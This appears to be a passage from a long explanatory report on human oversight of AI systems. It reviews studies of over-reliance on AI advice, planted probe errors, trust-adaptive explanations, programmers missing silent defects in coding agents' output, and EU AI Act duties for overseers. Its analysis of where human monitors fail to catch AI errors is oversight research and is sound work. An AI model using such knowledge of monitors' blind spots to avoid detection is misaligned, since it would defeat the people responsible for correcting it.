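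Players who over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. The test statistics imply that about seven in ten players stayed in the same group, compared with five in ten by chance. Personality was much less informative. None of the traits Swaroop and colleagues measured was a statistically significant predictor of over-reliance, though a few came close.

### Two planted errors

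If personality tests don't identify people who over-rely on AI, a designer can plant errors in the AI's advice and see who accepts them. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) calls these planted errors probe questions. The study used them to choose the right kind of advice for each participant, while airport security uses a similar method to keep baggage screeners alert.

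In the first experiment, 147 people played the alien game for 20 minutes. During the first half, every fourth puzzle was a probe, starting with the third. Easy probes distinguished over-reliers from other players better than hard ones did. Even a careful player may fail to solve a hard puzzle and accept the AI's answer, but anyone who accepts a wrong answer to an easy one probably hasn't checked it.

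The best type of probe was an easy puzzle with delayed advice. Two of these probes classified 92% of players correctly, and players reached the second after about six minutes. Adding response times, personality scores or how often players agreed with the AI did not improve accuracy.

The 92% figure overstates how well the probes predict what people will do next. The paper's introduction applies it to over-reliance on later puzzles, but the method section defines over-reliers by their behaviour in the first half, which includes the probes. At the pace reported, a typical player would have seen about three probes in that half and only two or three other errors. The two probes therefore made up over a third of the score they were supposed to predict. If three in ten players change groups between the halves of a session, as the 2024 results suggest, no label based on the first half can be right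 about the second half 92% of the time.

The figure also comes from a small sample. Each player saw one of four types of probe, so only about 37 saw the best type, which the researchers picked after seeing the results.

### Does personalised advice help?

Swaroop and colleagues based their rules for choosing advice on what had given each group the best accuracy in the earlier experiment. The rules depended on the player's group, the puzzle's difficulty and whether the AI was certain of its answer.

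Over-reliers got immediate advice when the AI was certain and no advice when it was uncertain.

The other players got immediate advice unless the puzzle was easy and the AI was certain, in which case the advice was delayed.

In the second experiment, 526 people played until they had answered two easy probes. The game then classified them and gave them advice under one of four conditions. The table shows their accuracy minus the AI's, in percentage points.

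| | Over-reliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for the player's own group | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Rules for the other group | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Always immediate advice | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| A random choice for each puzzle | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Personalised advice did no better overall than always giving immediate advice. But users who over-relied on the AI were significantly more accurate with the rules tailored to them than in any other condition. The other users did about equally well in every condition.

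The table suggests a simpler design in which everyone gets the over-reliers' rules. Over-reliers scored +3 with those rules and the others scored +8, so the average would be about +6, compared with +4 for personalised advice. The others were also faster with the over-reliers' rules than with their own, at 40 seconds per puzzle instead of 51. However, nobody tested this design as a separate condition, and the accuracy difference among the others was not significant. In the smaller first experiment, the careful players did slightly worse with the over-reliers' rules (0 against +3), though they did best with immediate advice all the time (+8). Neither experiment shows each group doing best with its own rules, which is the result that would justify sorting people.

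The over-reliers' rules also had an unrealistic advantage. In this game, the AI was "uncertain" exactly when its recommendation was wrong, so over-reliers with their own rules never saw a wrong recommendation after the probes, only second-best ones. Hiding wrong advice would help almost anyone who tends to accept it. Real AI systems are sometimes confident and wrong, and human monitors most need to catch those errors. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that good uncertainty estimates may not be realistic.

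Another difficulty is that the way the system gave advice changed how much people relied on it. In the second half of the session, careful players accepted 18% of wrong recommendations if they had received a random mixture of advice, and 41% if they had received the rules meant for them. Those rules gave them immediate advice on most puzzles, and many seem not to have learned to check it first. A system that classifies someone as careful and then relaxes its precautions could therefore make that person less careful, and it would need to keep planting errors to detect the change.

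It's also unclear how far over-reliance in this game reflects ability. In both experiments, over-reliers said they had put in less effort. Participants received $7 regardless of performance, and only the top performers got a $3 bonus, so accepting the AI's answers was an easy way to earn most of the money. A bonus for each correct answer might have reduced over-reliance without personalisation.

Planting errors is harder at work than in a game, because someone has to know the right answer to each test case and the user must not recognise it as a test. Swaroop and colleagues note that a doctor will know when a patient is fake. Giving wrong advice about a real patient would be dangerous, so a hospital would probably have to use old cases with confirmed diagnoses.

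### Adapting to changes in trust

A label assigned at the start of a session cannot reflect later changes in how much someone trusts the AI. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people rate their trust from 0 to 10 after every problem, and changed the AI's behaviour on the next problem if the rating was very low or very high.

Each person solved 30 problems. Some answered school science questions with two options, while doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. Afterwards they learned the correct answer. The researchers measured reliance only when the first answer differed from the AI's. This leaves out people who would have made the AI's mistake anyway, who count as over-reliers in the alien game.

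Without any intervention, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The analysis pooled everyone's answers, so high trust might be a passing state or a lasting trait of some doctors.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried three main remedies.

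When trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer.

When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which gave reasons why its answer might be wrong.

In a separate experiment, people whose trust was above 8 instead had to wait ten seconds before giving their final answer.

The paper reports that inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38% and accuracy improved by up to 20%. The 38% comes from the supporting explanations, which are meant to stop people rejecting good advice, so it is not mainly a reduction in over-reliance. Counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23% when trust was high and produced the 20% improvement in accuracy. The 38% and 20% figures are each the best result from three versions of the experiment, and they cover only cases where the person had first disagreed with the AI and trust was very low or very high. The gains across all problems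 were smaller.

"Inappropriate reliance" is the share of wrong recommendations a user accepts (over-reliance) plus the share of correct ones they reject (under-reliance). If someone accepts 40% of wrong recommendations and rejects 50% of correct ones, the total is 90%, but this doesn't mean that 90% of their decisions were bad, because the two rates have different denominators.

Forced pauses reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy when trust was high. When trust was low, showing a message for ten seconds that the AI was "thinking" did not help. The AI did no extra reasoning during that time. No group had to pause on every problem, so the experiment can't show whether pauses need to depend on trust.

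The tests of explanations did include a group that always saw them. Always showing supporting explanations helped less than showing them only when trust was low, and it made the doctors less accurate. Always showing counter-explanations also worked less well, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. This is some of the better evidence that adapting to the user can beat a uniform design. But the groups had only 20 or 30 people each, and the reported significance tests compare adaptive explanations with no explanations, not with constant ones.

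Another possibility is that explanations work better when they are rare, however much the person trusts the aid at the time. A control group like the one in the NASA brain-signal experiments would test this. Each member would get as many explanations as someone in the adaptive condition, but at moments taken from another person's session.

Comparing only the low-trust moments may also bias the result, because explanations may raise some people's trust above 5 and so remove them from the comparison. The remaining low-trust moments may then come from different kinds of people in the two groups, even though the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

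The method also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions. When people's trust was high, they accepted 42% of its wrong answers if they saw counter-explanations and 56% if they didn't.

In all these experiments, including the one with Llama, people reported their trust after each problem, and the system used those reports. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of answers only in a separate analysis, and the system did not use those estimates. They compared five methods, such as counting how often the AI had recently been right. The estimates correlated with reported trust at between .25 and .51 in new sessions. None of the methods was good at picking out moments of very high or very low trust. The best had an F1 score of about .5, which is roughly what a method would get if it found half of those moments and half of the moments it flagged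 were wrong.

The trust ratings also followed immediate feedback about who was right, which monitors of real systems seldom get.

### Learning which help works for whom

The alien game's designers decided in advance what would help people who over-rely on AI. Another approach is to try different kinds of help on each person and keep what works. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, by Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, presents Modiste, a system that does this without any prior information about the person.

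For each new case, Modiste estimates how likely the person is to make an error with each form of help, and chooses the form with the lowest estimate. In one version, it finds the most similar cases the person has already done and averages the errors for each form of help. Suppose a woman has answered eight similar maths questions. She got three out of four right alone and two out of four right after seeing a language model's answer. Modiste would estimate her error rate at 25% alone and 50% with the model, so it would probably hide the model's answer to the next question. It then adds the result to her record. Early on, it has to try forms of help it has rarely used, since otherwise a few unlucky answers could rule out a good form of help for the rest of the session. Methods that balance trying out options with using the one that has worked best so far are called contextual bandits.

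Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste with 80 people on two tasks. In the first, 30 people identified animals in 100 pictures, either alone, with a model's prediction or with the consensus of other people. The version of Modiste that looks for similar cases led to significantly fewer errors in the last ten pictures than any fixed form of help. It also did better than a uniform policy based on a majority vote among the policies learned from ten earlier participants.

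Each condition had only five people, and the researchers had built the task to make varied help useful. They degraded some pictures so that the model was reliable for deer and cats and the consensus was reliable for horses and frogs. The best help therefore depended mostly on the animal, and a single rule that chose the help by animal should have worked for nearly everyone. Modiste's success shows that it can learn such a rule quickly from one person's answers, but not that people needed different rules. The majority-vote policy may just have been a poor uniform rule.

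The second task was a fairer test of differences between people. Fifty participants answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without an early language model's answers. Modiste often hid the model's answers to maths questions from people who were good at maths, because the model was weak at maths. On average, participants using Modiste did no better than those who always saw the model's answers, since most people did better with its answers, but performance varied less from person to person with Modiste.

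Modiste learns only from cases where it receives immediate feedback on whether the person was right. At a failure rate of 1%, 60 cases would usually contain one failure or none.

### Harvard's adaptive system

A larger project at Harvard avoids learning from scratch with each user. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues used data from earlier participants to work out in advance what help to give in each situation. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, reports that the work has now appeared in the journal *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*. An earlier version, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dates from March 2024.

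The task was to prescribe exercise for fictional patients. First, 142 people made a series of these decisions while the system randomly gave them no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or advice only if they asked for it. A program then used reinforcement learning to find which option led to the best results in each situation, counting its effects on later decisions as well as the current one. Each situation was defined by the AI's certainty, an estimate of the person's knowledge, and the person's need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy thinking.

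In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, some participants got help that a program selected to improve their accuracy. They made significantly more accurate decisions than those who always got a recommendation with an explanation. They were also more accurate than those who always got an explanation alone and those who got random help. These experiments are stronger evidence than the alien game against using a single fixed form of help, because their samples were larger and the advantage appeared in both.

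This is weaker evidence for fitting help to the person, because the program also responded to the AI's certainty, and withholding a recommendation when the AI is uncertain could help everyone. To isolate the benefit of personalisation, researchers would have to compare the full program with one that adjusts to the AI's certainty but not to the person. None of the fixed or random forms of help works that way.

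In one study where help was available on request, people with high need for cognition were more than twice as likely to ask for it as people with low need for cognition. Adaptable automation, which leaves the choice to users, may therefore be least helpful to people who are less inclined to think a decision through.

Buçinca and colleagues also tried choosing help to improve people's own skill, with less reliable results. This help led to more learning than help chosen to improve accuracy only in the first experiment, and only among people with low need for cognition. That is a drawback for monitoring, because in simulated air traffic control, people who were better at the manual task also dealt better with automation failures. Help that makes people's immediate decisions more accurate won't necessarily prepare them to catch errors in the future.

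### Can a questionnaire replace the record?

A short questionnaire would be more convenient than planted errors for identifying over-reliers, but the traits linked to over-reliance vary from one sample to the next. In the first 2025 experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, over-reliers had lower need for cognition and were less open to experience. In the second, neither difference was significant, but over-reliers were more agreeable, less neurotic and less willing to consider opposing opinions.

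The relations in the first experiment were also weaker than they look. The paper gives correlations of −.41 for need for cognition and −.47 for openness, but correlations that large among 147 people would have p-values far below the reported .038 and .020. Those p-values match correlations of about −.17 and −.19, which would explain 3–4% of the variance. Willingness to consider opposing opinions looks more promising, but only the second experiment measured it.

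In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues studied 140 radiologists and found that years of experience and other easily observed characteristics poorly predicted how much AI assistance helped each of them. A hospital that gave the AI only to its junior radiologists could therefore easily give it to the wrong people.

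Whether it is sensible to rely on an AI depends on how accurate the person is without it. If an aid is right 80% of the time, someone who is right 60% of the time alone has good reason to follow it, but someone who is right 95% of the time does not. A trust questionnaire may fail to predict reliance because it doesn't measure skill.

In *Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search*, Bancilhon, Siqi-Liu and colleagues (2025) had participants look for a letter T among Ls, first alone and then with and without an AI's advice. The researchers matched the AI's rates of hits and false alarms to each participant's own, so that everyone had equally good reason to follow it. They then related reliance to questionnaires on personality, trust in automation and need for cognition. Their conference abstract gives the design but no results. The target was present in half of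 the trials, so a questionnaire that predicted reliance in this task would still need testing with rare targets before an employer used it to choose monitors.

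## Programmers checking the work of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a request in ordinary language, plans the change and edits the program's files itself. A programmer can then pass on the finished code without reading it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how often programmers notice when an agent's code is wrong.

### Code that passes the checks and is still wrong

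Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks in a laboratory. In each task, they asked a coding agent to write one function, such as one that calculates what a member owes after charges and refunds. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit the function only after it passed a set of automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

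The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two of the six tasks, its code was correct. In two, it had an obvious defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. For example, the billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but anyone who tried a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance was not zero.

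Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39%. Of the 43 misses with a valid confidence rating, 34 (79%) came with a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 that the code met every requirement. Confidence also hardly varied with the difficulty of the task, averaging 4.08 on a task where one person in 12 found the defect and 4.50 on the billing task, where nine in 12 did. An interface that offered extra help only to programmers who said they were unsure would therefore cover few of the misses.

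In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did more than run the required checks, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. They often had to think of an example on which the code might fail before there was any signal to notice, whereas in a vigilance test the signal appears on its own.

### Skill, experience and working memory

Thinking of the right example takes programming knowledge, and the success rates fit this. Participants who rated themselves as beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, compared with 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced ones. The rank correlation between proficiency and success was .34 and statistically significant. Experience with AI agents was unrelated to success, so frequent users had apparently not learned to check better. Manual skill also predicted who dealt well with automation failures in air traffic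 control.

The groups were small, with six beginners, 23 intermediate programmers and seven advanced ones. The beginners caught two of 12 defects (17%), and the advanced programmers caught eight of 14 (57%). If each defect counts as a separate trial, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48% for beginners and from 29% to 82% for advanced programmers. An employer who hired only advanced programmers might still find that they missed nearly half of such defects.

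A larger experiment found no benefit of expertise. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers each judged ten assertions, about half of them incorrect, written by older OpenAI models. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true of a function's output, for instance that a list is sorted. Participants correctly classified 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both cases. Programming experience, Python expertise, practice in writing assertions and use of language models did not predict their accuracy.

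These figures include false alarms, unlike the outcome in the agent experiment. Participants rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.6 and a criterion (c) of about 0.33. They could barely tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, and leaned towards accepting assertions. With a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 62% of the errors but also rejected about 38% of the correct assertions. Urging programmers to be more suspicious would therefore create a good deal of unnecessary work.

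The two results on expertise may be compatible. Judging an assertion mostly requires following a short piece of logic, whereas finding a defect in the agent's code also required testing and repairing the code, where skill could help more. The null result is also not decisive, because about five incorrect assertions per person give a noisy score and most participants already rated their Python proficiency as moderate or better. Kaufman and colleagues treat this part of their analysis as exploratory.

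Neither experiment tested attention or working memory. The closest evidence on working memory comes from a study of code review, *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019). In it, 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed one small and two large code changes in an open-source system to which the researchers had added defects. The researchers also measured working memory capacity for 45 of the 50. Capacity was moderately associated with finding "delocalised" defects, which a reviewer can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. It had almost no association with finding other defects.

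This suggests that a working memory score would predict whether a reviewer catches some of the agent's silent defects but not others. In one task, the agent's code merged duplicate tags correctly and then undid part of the work in its final sorting step, so a reviewer had to relate two steps. In another, the code used "less than or equal to" in a single comparison where "less than" was right. Only one person in 12 succeeded on that task, and a better memory would probably not have helped the other 11.

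Baum and colleagues conclude that reviewers with average abilities can still deliver valuable results, and they support mixed review teams. They found that reviewers detected a larger share of defects in small changes than in large ones. An employer could ask every agent for small changes without testing reviewers' memory.

### Do the same people miss both defects?

Each participant faced two silent defects, one in each round of three tasks, so it is possible to ask whether the same people missed both. Dissanayake and colleagues do not make this comparison. The calculation here is a new one from their published counts. They report that 16 people caught one silent defect and missed the other. The remaining 12 catches must then belong to six people who caught both, which leaves 13 who caught neither. (The 36th participant had only one scored silent defect, and missed it.)

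| | Caught both | Caught one | Caught neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed among 35 people | 6 | 16 | 13 |
| Expected if everyone has a 40% chance | 5.6 | 16.8 | 12.6 |
| Expected if chances differ only by proficiency group | 5.8 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Expected if half of people have a 60% chance and half 20% | 7.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

The observed numbers are almost exactly what we would expect if everyone had the same 40% chance, but they are just as close to those expected from the success rates of the three proficiency groups. Even the last row, which assumes that half of the people are three times as good as the other half, differs from the observed numbers by only one or two people. The check therefore provides no evidence of a lasting difference between people, but it cannot rule out a large one.

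People did better in the second round. After adjusting for that, catching the first defect correlated at about .11 with catching the second. With 35 people, the true value could plausibly be anything from −.23 to .43. One defect per person cannot reveal a trait, and two are barely better. If the true correlation were .11, a score with a reliability of .80 would require about 32 silent defects per programmer, which would take more than four hours even without any correct code in between.

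Differences between the tasks make the comparison even weaker. Resolution rates ran from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Someone whose two silent defects were in tasks with rates of 8% and 25% would be expected to catch an average of 0.33 defects, compared with 1.25 for someone whose tasks had rates of 75% and 50%. Equally able people could therefore look consistently bad or consistently good because of the tasks they were given. If a hard task was paired with an easy one, a real difference between people would be harder to see. A better test would give everyone the same long series of defects, in varying order, with correct code mixed in.

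### Signs that someone is really checking

An interface might be able to detect when a programmer is checking badly, even if nobody can predict which programmers will miss a defect. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded keystrokes and cursor movements, tracked gaze with smart glasses, and measured heart activity and breathing with a watch.

Time spent on a task was the clearest sign of whether participants had dealt with the silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They also went without typing for 62% of the time on the successful tasks and 43% on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. The amount of typing and cursor movement did not distinguish the two, so a system that used such activity to measure attention would produce misleading results.

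Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked each piece of work. Differences in ratings between people were only weakly related to how long they spent or how many tests they ran, but people gave higher ratings on tasks where they spent longer than usual. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught.

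None of this yet gives a usable warning. Programmers who find a defect take longer overall because they then have to repair the code and test it again. Some of the pauses may be people waiting for the agent to make a correction. Participants rated their thoroughness after finishing, when those who had found a defect had good reason to feel thorough. Only what happened before a person recognised the defect could serve as a warning, as with the eye movements in the experiment on near-perfect automation.

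Gaze did not reliably distinguish successes from misses. Across all the tasks, people fixed their eyes on a new point 147 times a minute when they succeeded and 167 times when they missed. But the 16 people with one success and one miss made about seven more fixations a minute on the successful task. After the researchers adjusted for time on task and other influences, the results were too uncertain to show a relation between fixation rate and success. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish successes from misses, or correct code from defective code.

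Dissanayake and colleagues suggest from these results that any help based on sensing "may need to be personalized". The reversal in the gaze data is a fair reason to avoid a single threshold for everyone, because a rule based on the group could be backwards for an individual. But a personal baseline only removes differences between people, so it would not help with the heart and breathing measures, which looked alike whether the same person succeeded or failed. The researchers note that averages over a whole task may hide brief changes, so finer measurements could still reveal a difference. However, two silent defects per person are far too few to build a personal model and test it on new cases.

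A personal threshold also differs from a personal interface, because it would determine when the system acts, and the action could be the same for everybody. All 36 participants used the same interface, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether different people need different help.

The study's more promising leads concern help that could be given to everyone. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often. Every group got this feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. A visible failure may also have briefly improved people's checking. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes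 from six people, too few for a designer to rely on, but it would be simple to test planting an occasional visible error against doing nothing.

### Using a submarine to estimate its operator's load

Another proposal, in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), would use data a submarine already records to estimate how much a sailor can take on, without measuring the sailor. In the paper's example, the sailor runs the combat systems and also watches a cybersecurity display for nearly a thousand connected devices. AI software investigates anomalies on the network and sends its reasoning for review faster than anyone can read it.

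The system would rate the sailor's load as high if there were more than 15 vessels nearby, three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, or a torpedo in the water, and as low if the submarine was running deep. It would combine this rating with an estimate of the risk in each alert to choose whether to handle the alert automatically, show the sailor the single riskiest step, ask for a full review or pass the alert to specialists on shore. As load rose, fewer low-value alerts would reach the sailor. A separate estimate of the submarine's exposure to attack would lower the threshold for showing alerts when outside connections were open.

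Conklin and colleagues have not tested whether this works. They call their main claim, that such data predict how badly people review alerts, a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result, and they say the thresholds still need calibrating. There is some reason to doubt the claim, because workload did not predict how controllers responded to automation failures in earlier simulations of air traffic control. The proposal is also inconsistent about when help is available. They argue that the conditions that overload the sailor also cut the submarine off from the shore, but under their rules load is low when the submarine is deep and out of contact, and high at periscope depth, where it can communicate if it is allowed to transmit.

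Unlike sensors on the body, the method doesn't require anyone to wear anything, and it needs no new baseline when new watchstanders come on duty. But it estimates load for the whole room and adapts by one rule for everyone, so an expert and a novice would get the same number of alerts under the same conditions. Conklin and colleagues require that the automation not disadvantage watchstanders whose baseline capacity differs, but they don't explain how the system would identify them.

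Withholding alerts could also cause the problem it is meant to solve, because people who see only what the AI selects may stop questioning it. The proposed system therefore records everything the AI handles alone and regularly sends the sailor some of those cases to review. A trial could plant simulated intrusions during busy and quiet periods, and compare this system with one that ranks alerts by risk alone. If ranking by risk alone caught as many intrusions, the submarine's data would not be improving detection.

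### Where attention fits among the conditions of oversight

A sailor or programmer can pay close attention and still fail to prevent harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues list five preconditions for effective oversight, meaning oversight that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Three concern monitoring. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. The other two concern intervention. The overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable action has to exist.

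Attention matters mainly for detection. Gaube and colleagues list lapses of attention among the problems that affect detection, along with poor motivation, lack of training and badly designed displays. They suggest clearer interfaces, prioritised alerts and training in what to look for, all of which an employer could provide to everyone. Specialists from several fields developed the framework through a seminar and applied it to four kinds of work by describing how oversight would be organised. The framework is a way of finding gaps, but they did not measure whether using it leads people to catch more errors.

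It is useful for sorting the 43 silent defects that programmers failed to resolve.

| What the programmer did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general ways, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to resolve it | 4 |

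The last four cases are failures of intervention, and the five before them look like failures of interpretation, though a careless glance at the output could explain some. In the other 34, people never produced the evidence. Inattention could explain many of these, but people may also not have known what might go wrong, or not have cared enough to find out. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort. A test of attention could predict only the misses that inattention caused, and the records do not show how many there were.

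*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar list by the philosopher Sarah Sterz and others, which separates ability from willingness more sharply. According to the list, an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Fatigue weakens self-control, while indifference is a matter of intentions, so a rest break might help a tired programmer but not a bored one.

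The task can also make careful checking impossible. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Selecting more attentive participants would have made little difference, but more time or a sensible way to choose which answers to check would have helped everyone.

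## What the EU's AI Act requires of overseers and of systems that profile them

Suppose an electricity company has an AI system that detects dangerous faults in its network and disconnects the affected lines. Staff in a control room watch the system for errors. The company tests their attention, tracks their gaze during their shifts, and gives low scorers more alerts and fewer screens.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 could apply to both this company's fault detector and the software that profiles its monitors, since both may be AI systems. Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. *Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists safety components in the supply of electricity among the high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) narrow this to companies that a member state has identified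 as critical, and this section assumes that this company is one of them. Ordinary coding agents are not on the list, and the Act exempts AI used only for military purposes, so the rules would not help most programmers or drone operators.

### The interface and the people assigned to it

Article 14 mainly addresses the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output. All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

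People can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it, so a provider could put a warning about over-reliance on every screen without helping anyone notice a missed fault. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal article, discusses how hard it would be to enforce the duty to make overseers aware of the bias, and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. For example, people monitor worse when they have other tasks, and a provider has little control over how much other work an employer gives them.

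Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation using the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. In the control room, the person monitoring would need to know the network well enough to recognise a fault the AI has missed, and be allowed to act on it in time.

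Neither article requires the company to adapt the interface to each monitor. Article 14 ties oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and the provider must identify those measures before it knows who will be on shift. The Act sets no minimum hit rate, but a lawyer could argue that a monitor who keeps missing faults on the standard display lacks the "necessary support". Even then, the company could respond with training, a second person to monitor the system, or a better display for everyone.

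The articles don't rule out adaptation either, since Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. But the company must still follow the provider's instructions. If those instructions require each overseer to have all six screens, the company cannot take three away from low scorers. Even if the instructions allow it, someone else has to watch those three screens.

Testing could also create a legal problem for the company. If the company believes a low score shows that a monitor cannot detect faults, it will struggle to explain why it assigned her to monitor the system. The correlations found so far rarely justify that belief about one person.

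### When the company's own tool is high-risk

The Act covers only AI, and its Recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover a test with a fixed scoring formula and a cut-off chosen by a manager, but it would cover software that learned from past shifts how to turn test scores and gaze data into a risk rating.

If the tool is AI, point 4 of Annex III decides most of the question. It covers recruitment and selection, decisions on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. The draft guidelines suggest these answers for different versions of the company's tool:

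| What the tool does | Within point 4? |
|---|---|
| Scores applicants' attention to help decide whom to hire | Yes |
| Gives low scorers fewer screens | Probably |
| Sends each monitor's gaze record to a supervisor for appraisal | Yes |
| Warns a drowsy monitor, purely for safety | No |
| Tells only the monitor that she has neglected a screen | No |
| Gives everyone the same alerts and screens | No |

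The hiring test closely resembles a system that the European Commission classes as high-risk. In that example, from the Commission's *Employment* page, cameras and sensors measure pilot candidates' visual acuity and reaction speed, and the system checks the results against a threshold.

Taking away screens looks like allocating tasks by a personal trait. The European Commission includes personality tests and behavioural scores among the data that can make a task allocation high-risk, but excludes allocation by a required professional accreditation, such as a forklift permit. So the company might be able to reserve the hardest screens for people who have passed a required course on them. It is less clear whether extra alerts count as task allocation, since they change how someone does a task rather than which task she gets.

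The exception for safety monitoring is difficult to apply to people whose job is safety, because a record of where a control-room operator looked can be used to assess both safety and her job performance. The draft exempts systems used "purely and exclusively" for medical or safety reasons, so the company would probably lose the exemption if it also used the record in appraisals. A note in the draft treats measurements of fatigue, brain waves and heart rate the same way.

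Some tools on the Annex III list escape high-risk status because they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Tools that profile people can't use this exemption. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like a person's work performance, reliability or behaviour, and rating a monitor's attention fits that definition well. Having a supervisor approve each change would not by itself alter the classification. Buying the attention test from one firm and the scheduling software from another would not alter it either, if their joint output materially influences decisions about individual monitors.

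Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, a company that develops such a tool and puts it into service under its own name is also its provider. It would then have both sets of duties, including making the profiling tool open to human oversight. The company would have to inform the monitors and their representatives before using the tool at work.

### Fatigue, boredom and the ban on inferring emotions

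Article 5 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons.

Recital 18 of the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, and gives the example of systems that detect it in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The draft guidelines apply this to an in-car camera that tracks posture, eye closures and gaze to detect drowsiness. A similar camera that wakes a control room operator should also be acceptable.

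Boredom apparently counts as an emotion under the Act, because the European Commission lists "bored" among the emotions that a smart watch might monitor. This matters because, on the underload view of vigilance, boredom causes missed signals. Software might report from the same recording that an overseer is drowsy, that she has not looked at screen 3 for a minute, or that she is bored. The third report infers an emotion. The Act excludes the other two from emotion recognition, because the first concerns a physical state and the second only describes a visible movement.

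The company could say that it detects boredom for safety reasons, and the exception might well cover a system that gives a bored monitor something to do before she misses a fault. Keeping a monthly boredom score in her personnel file would be much harder to justify. Even a permitted system would normally be high-risk, because Annex III lists emotion recognition as its own category, separate from employment.

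### When the rules apply

The ban on inferring emotions has applied since 2 February 2025, the date that *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives for all the Article 5 bans. The bans became enforceable that August, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported about a year after they began that no authority had announced any enforcement.

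The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the Act, postpones the duties for high-risk systems, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. Articles 14 and 26 now apply to uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. They apply to AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws, such as cableways, from 2 August 2028.

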